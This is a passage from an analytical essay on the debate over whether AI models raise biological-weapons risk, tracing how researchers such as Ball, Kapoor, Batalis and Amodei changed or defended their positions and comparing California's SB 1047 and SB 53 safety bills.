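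Ball wanted legal liability to push companies toward those safeguards. If a model helped someone cause a pandemic, he expected a court to consider how much its information differed from what other AI systems or sources could provide. Kapoor and colleagues had raised a similar question about marginal risk in 2024, but a court would ask it after the harm had occurred.

Ball also recognized a weakness in relying on liability. A pandemic could do far more damage than any company could pay for, and a company that would go bankrupt anyway has little reason to spend more on preventing the worst outcome. For instance, a company worth $500 billion would bear at most a twentieth of the loss from a pandemic that did $10 trillion of damage. Ball called this "the canonical argument for regulation". It is a better argument for binding safety rules than for the transparency law he supported.

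His view of open-weight models became less certain. He had entered the field partly to defend them, because he feared a few companies would otherwise gain too much power. In 2025 he was willing to consider that open models might be "actually terrible". But he still thought nobody could reliably stop a malicious person from building one without massive government intrusion into private life. He had already called limiting the spread of knowledge and software "fiendishly difficult" in his 2024 article.

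Ball defended his opposition to SB 1047 by noting that no catastrophe had occurred that the bill would have prevented. This is true but proves little, because the bill was meant to prevent rare disasters, and most people on either side would have expected a single year to pass without one.

The legislation had also moved closer to Ball's position. After the 2024 veto, he told the Lawfare podcast that transparency about safety plans was "just a good idea in general for the industry", and SB 53 is mainly about transparency. Ball did change his mind about how soon the state should act, but his support for SB 53 is little evidence that the new biology findings persuaded him.

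### Researchers who wanted better evidence

Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, listed first on the February 2024 paper on open models, also worked on *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which was led by researchers at the AI company Cohere and appeared that December. It reviewed studies of whether language models would give attackers information and help them plan, and whether specialized biological software would help them create new agents. The researchers found many of the studies speculative, or limited in their methods and transparency. They wanted a sound account of how AI would lead to harm and a robust way to test it.

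Kapoor and Bommasani broadened their demand for evidence. In February, they and their co-authors asked what a model adds to existing dangers. By December, they also wanted researchers to examine every step from a model's answer to an attack.

The December conclusion was also more reassuring than the one in February, which had left the size of the risk open. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the December paper's statement that current language models and biological tools "do not pose an immediate risk".

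The essay argues that this conclusion was soon outdated, because by April 2025 OpenAI had "reversed its own assessment" and said its models were approaching high risk. But OpenAI's April statement was a warning about future models, so it does not contradict a finding about the models of 2024.

The VCT is a better reason to question the December paper. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already available when the paper came out, and it later outscored 75% of the virologists. The literature that Kapoor, Bommasani and their colleagues reviewed did not show how much practical advice such models could give. But their conclusion about immediate risk has held up fairly well for novices, since Active Site found no clear benefit even from the better models of mid-2025.

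The paper appeared again in the proceedings of a computer science conference held in June 2025. By then the VCT was out and Anthropic had applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. Republication is only weak evidence that the authors still held the same view, because conferences usually accept papers months in advance.

Ho and Berg complained that it was unclear where Anthropic's thresholds for uplift came from, but they still largely supported the company's decision to turn on its safeguards. This account comes from *AI and biological risk*, a forum post that discusses their review for Epoch AI.

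### From skill to motive

Stephanie Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, changed her position very little. In *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer available by April 2024, she argued that untrained people lack hands-on laboratory experience whether or not they have AI. She also warned that focusing on AI alone could distract from basic gaps in biosecurity. In February 2026, after the results of Active Site's trial came out, she repeated the second point in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, saying that closing those gaps would bring "the most bang for our buck".

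One gap she had in mind is that no US law requires DNA suppliers to check orders for dangerous sequences. Amodei agrees that this is a problem, and cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing a dangerous sequence. He supports mandatory screening, but as a complement to safeguards on models.

Batalis makes a good argument about where governments should focus their effort, but it is a weaker reason to worry less about models, because the controls she wants do not yet exist. Transformer reports that a Biden order would have required federally funded researchers to use suppliers that screen, starting in April 2025. Trump replaced it with a plan that would have covered other researchers too, but the deadline for a new framework passed without one. In February 2026, two senators introduced a bill to require screening.

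Batalis also raised the question of motive, saying that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon". Transformer notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet its deadliest modern biological attack is still the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. A month earlier, Amodei had written that he had rarely seen anyone raise this objection.

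Better test scores do not weaken this objection because, unlike the argument about web searches, it does not depend on what models can do. But the number of people with doctorates is weak evidence about how untrained people would behave if a model gave them the same abilities. As Amodei argues, highly trained people usually have more to lose.

Batalis drew a more cautious conclusion than the figures might suggest. She said there had been so few biological attacks that it was hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge or "something different" had stopped people. She left open which obstacle matters most, so her position is less confident than the usual argument from tacit knowledge.

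Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated attackers than about novices. Their example was a disgruntled virologist with a doctorate, who could make better use of a model's advice than an untrained person. If trained people are the greater danger, Active Site's trial of beginners gives neither side much evidence about that danger.

### Did the skeptics retreat?

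In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that skeptics in 2023 said all the necessary information was on Google. He claimed that once models were clearly providing more than that, the skeptics "retreated" to objecting that models were not useful from end to end and offered only theoretical information. He did not name any of the skeptics.

For this to be a retreat, the same people would have to have made the first argument and then adopted the second because evidence had defeated the first. The record from 2024 does not show that:

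| When | Who | What they said about practical obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI's researchers, who were not skeptics | Laboratory access and expertise were more likely to be the bottleneck than information |
| February 2024 | Kapoor and colleagues | Access to information might not be a major barrier |
| By April 2024 | Batalis | Untrained people lack laboratory experience, with or without AI |
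| By May 2024 | Ball | Equipment and experimentation limit attackers, and AI may not make this work much simpler |
| August 2024 | Lofgren and Eshoo | Governments should control the physical tools needed to make a weapon |
| December 2024 | *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* | Access to knowledge is only one part of the chain leading to harm |

All these statements came before the VCT, which in April 2025 provided the first major public evidence against the argument about web searches. In early 2024 the skeptics had no reason to abandon that argument, because the RAND and OpenAI experiments, though weak, seemed to support it.

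Amodei says that by the end of 2023 models were "clearly" giving more information than Google on some steps. He may be right, since Anthropic had been studying the question privately, but outsiders could not have known it. Even on the VCT, the first model to beat the median virologist was not released until February 2024.

Kapoor and colleagues made both arguments in the same paper. The argument from tacit knowledge predates chatbots. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* notes that people have written for decades about the importance of tacit knowledge in producing biological weapons, though others have often overlooked it.

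Amodei has a better case if he means the debate as a whole. Transformer also says early skepticism was based on the idea that models offered nothing a search engine did not. Since the VCT, that idea has been hard to defend for difficult laboratory problems, and skeptics' remaining arguments are about practical work and motive. The emphasis of the debate shifted, and some individuals may have switched from one objection to the other, but Amodei would need to name them to show this.

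Amodei's own Senate forecast was about whether a model could help someone through the whole process, so skeptics who ask that question are testing his forecast rather than adopting a fallback position.

Batalis raised motive when the latest laboratory evidence, if anything, favored the skeptics. The charge would be fairer if a later trial showed novices succeeding with models, and skeptics who had relied on the lack of hands-on skill then said that only motive had ever mattered.

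### How California used the findings

In his veto message, Newsom called for regulation based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, according to a July 2025 bill analysis by the California State Assembly. He then convened a working group to advise the state. The group's three leaders included Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, according to a California State Senate press release about the group's June 17, 2025 report. The report recommended a "trust, but verify" approach but did not endorse any bill.

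The final report took account of evidence that had appeared since its March draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) adds that several companies had reported that year that their models posed updated risks of enabling biological threats. California's advisers therefore had test scores and company warnings when they finished the report, but Active Site did not hold its first laboratory session until nine days later.

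SB 53, which followed the group's recommendations, is "much narrower than its predecessor", in the words of a September analysis by the California State Assembly. The blog post *Guide to SB 1047* and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* give details of the two bills:

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat |
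| Fines | 10% of the cost of computing for training after a first violation that causes harm, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation |

For a model that needed $100 million of computing, the first fine under SB 1047 would have been $10 million, ten times the maximum for a violation of SB 53. Both bills required developers to publish safety plans, but SB 53 omits the shutdown requirement that angered many opponents of SB 1047. It requires companies to publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments, including those for biological weapons. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks this transparency is not enough, because a company can disclose a danger without having to reduce it.
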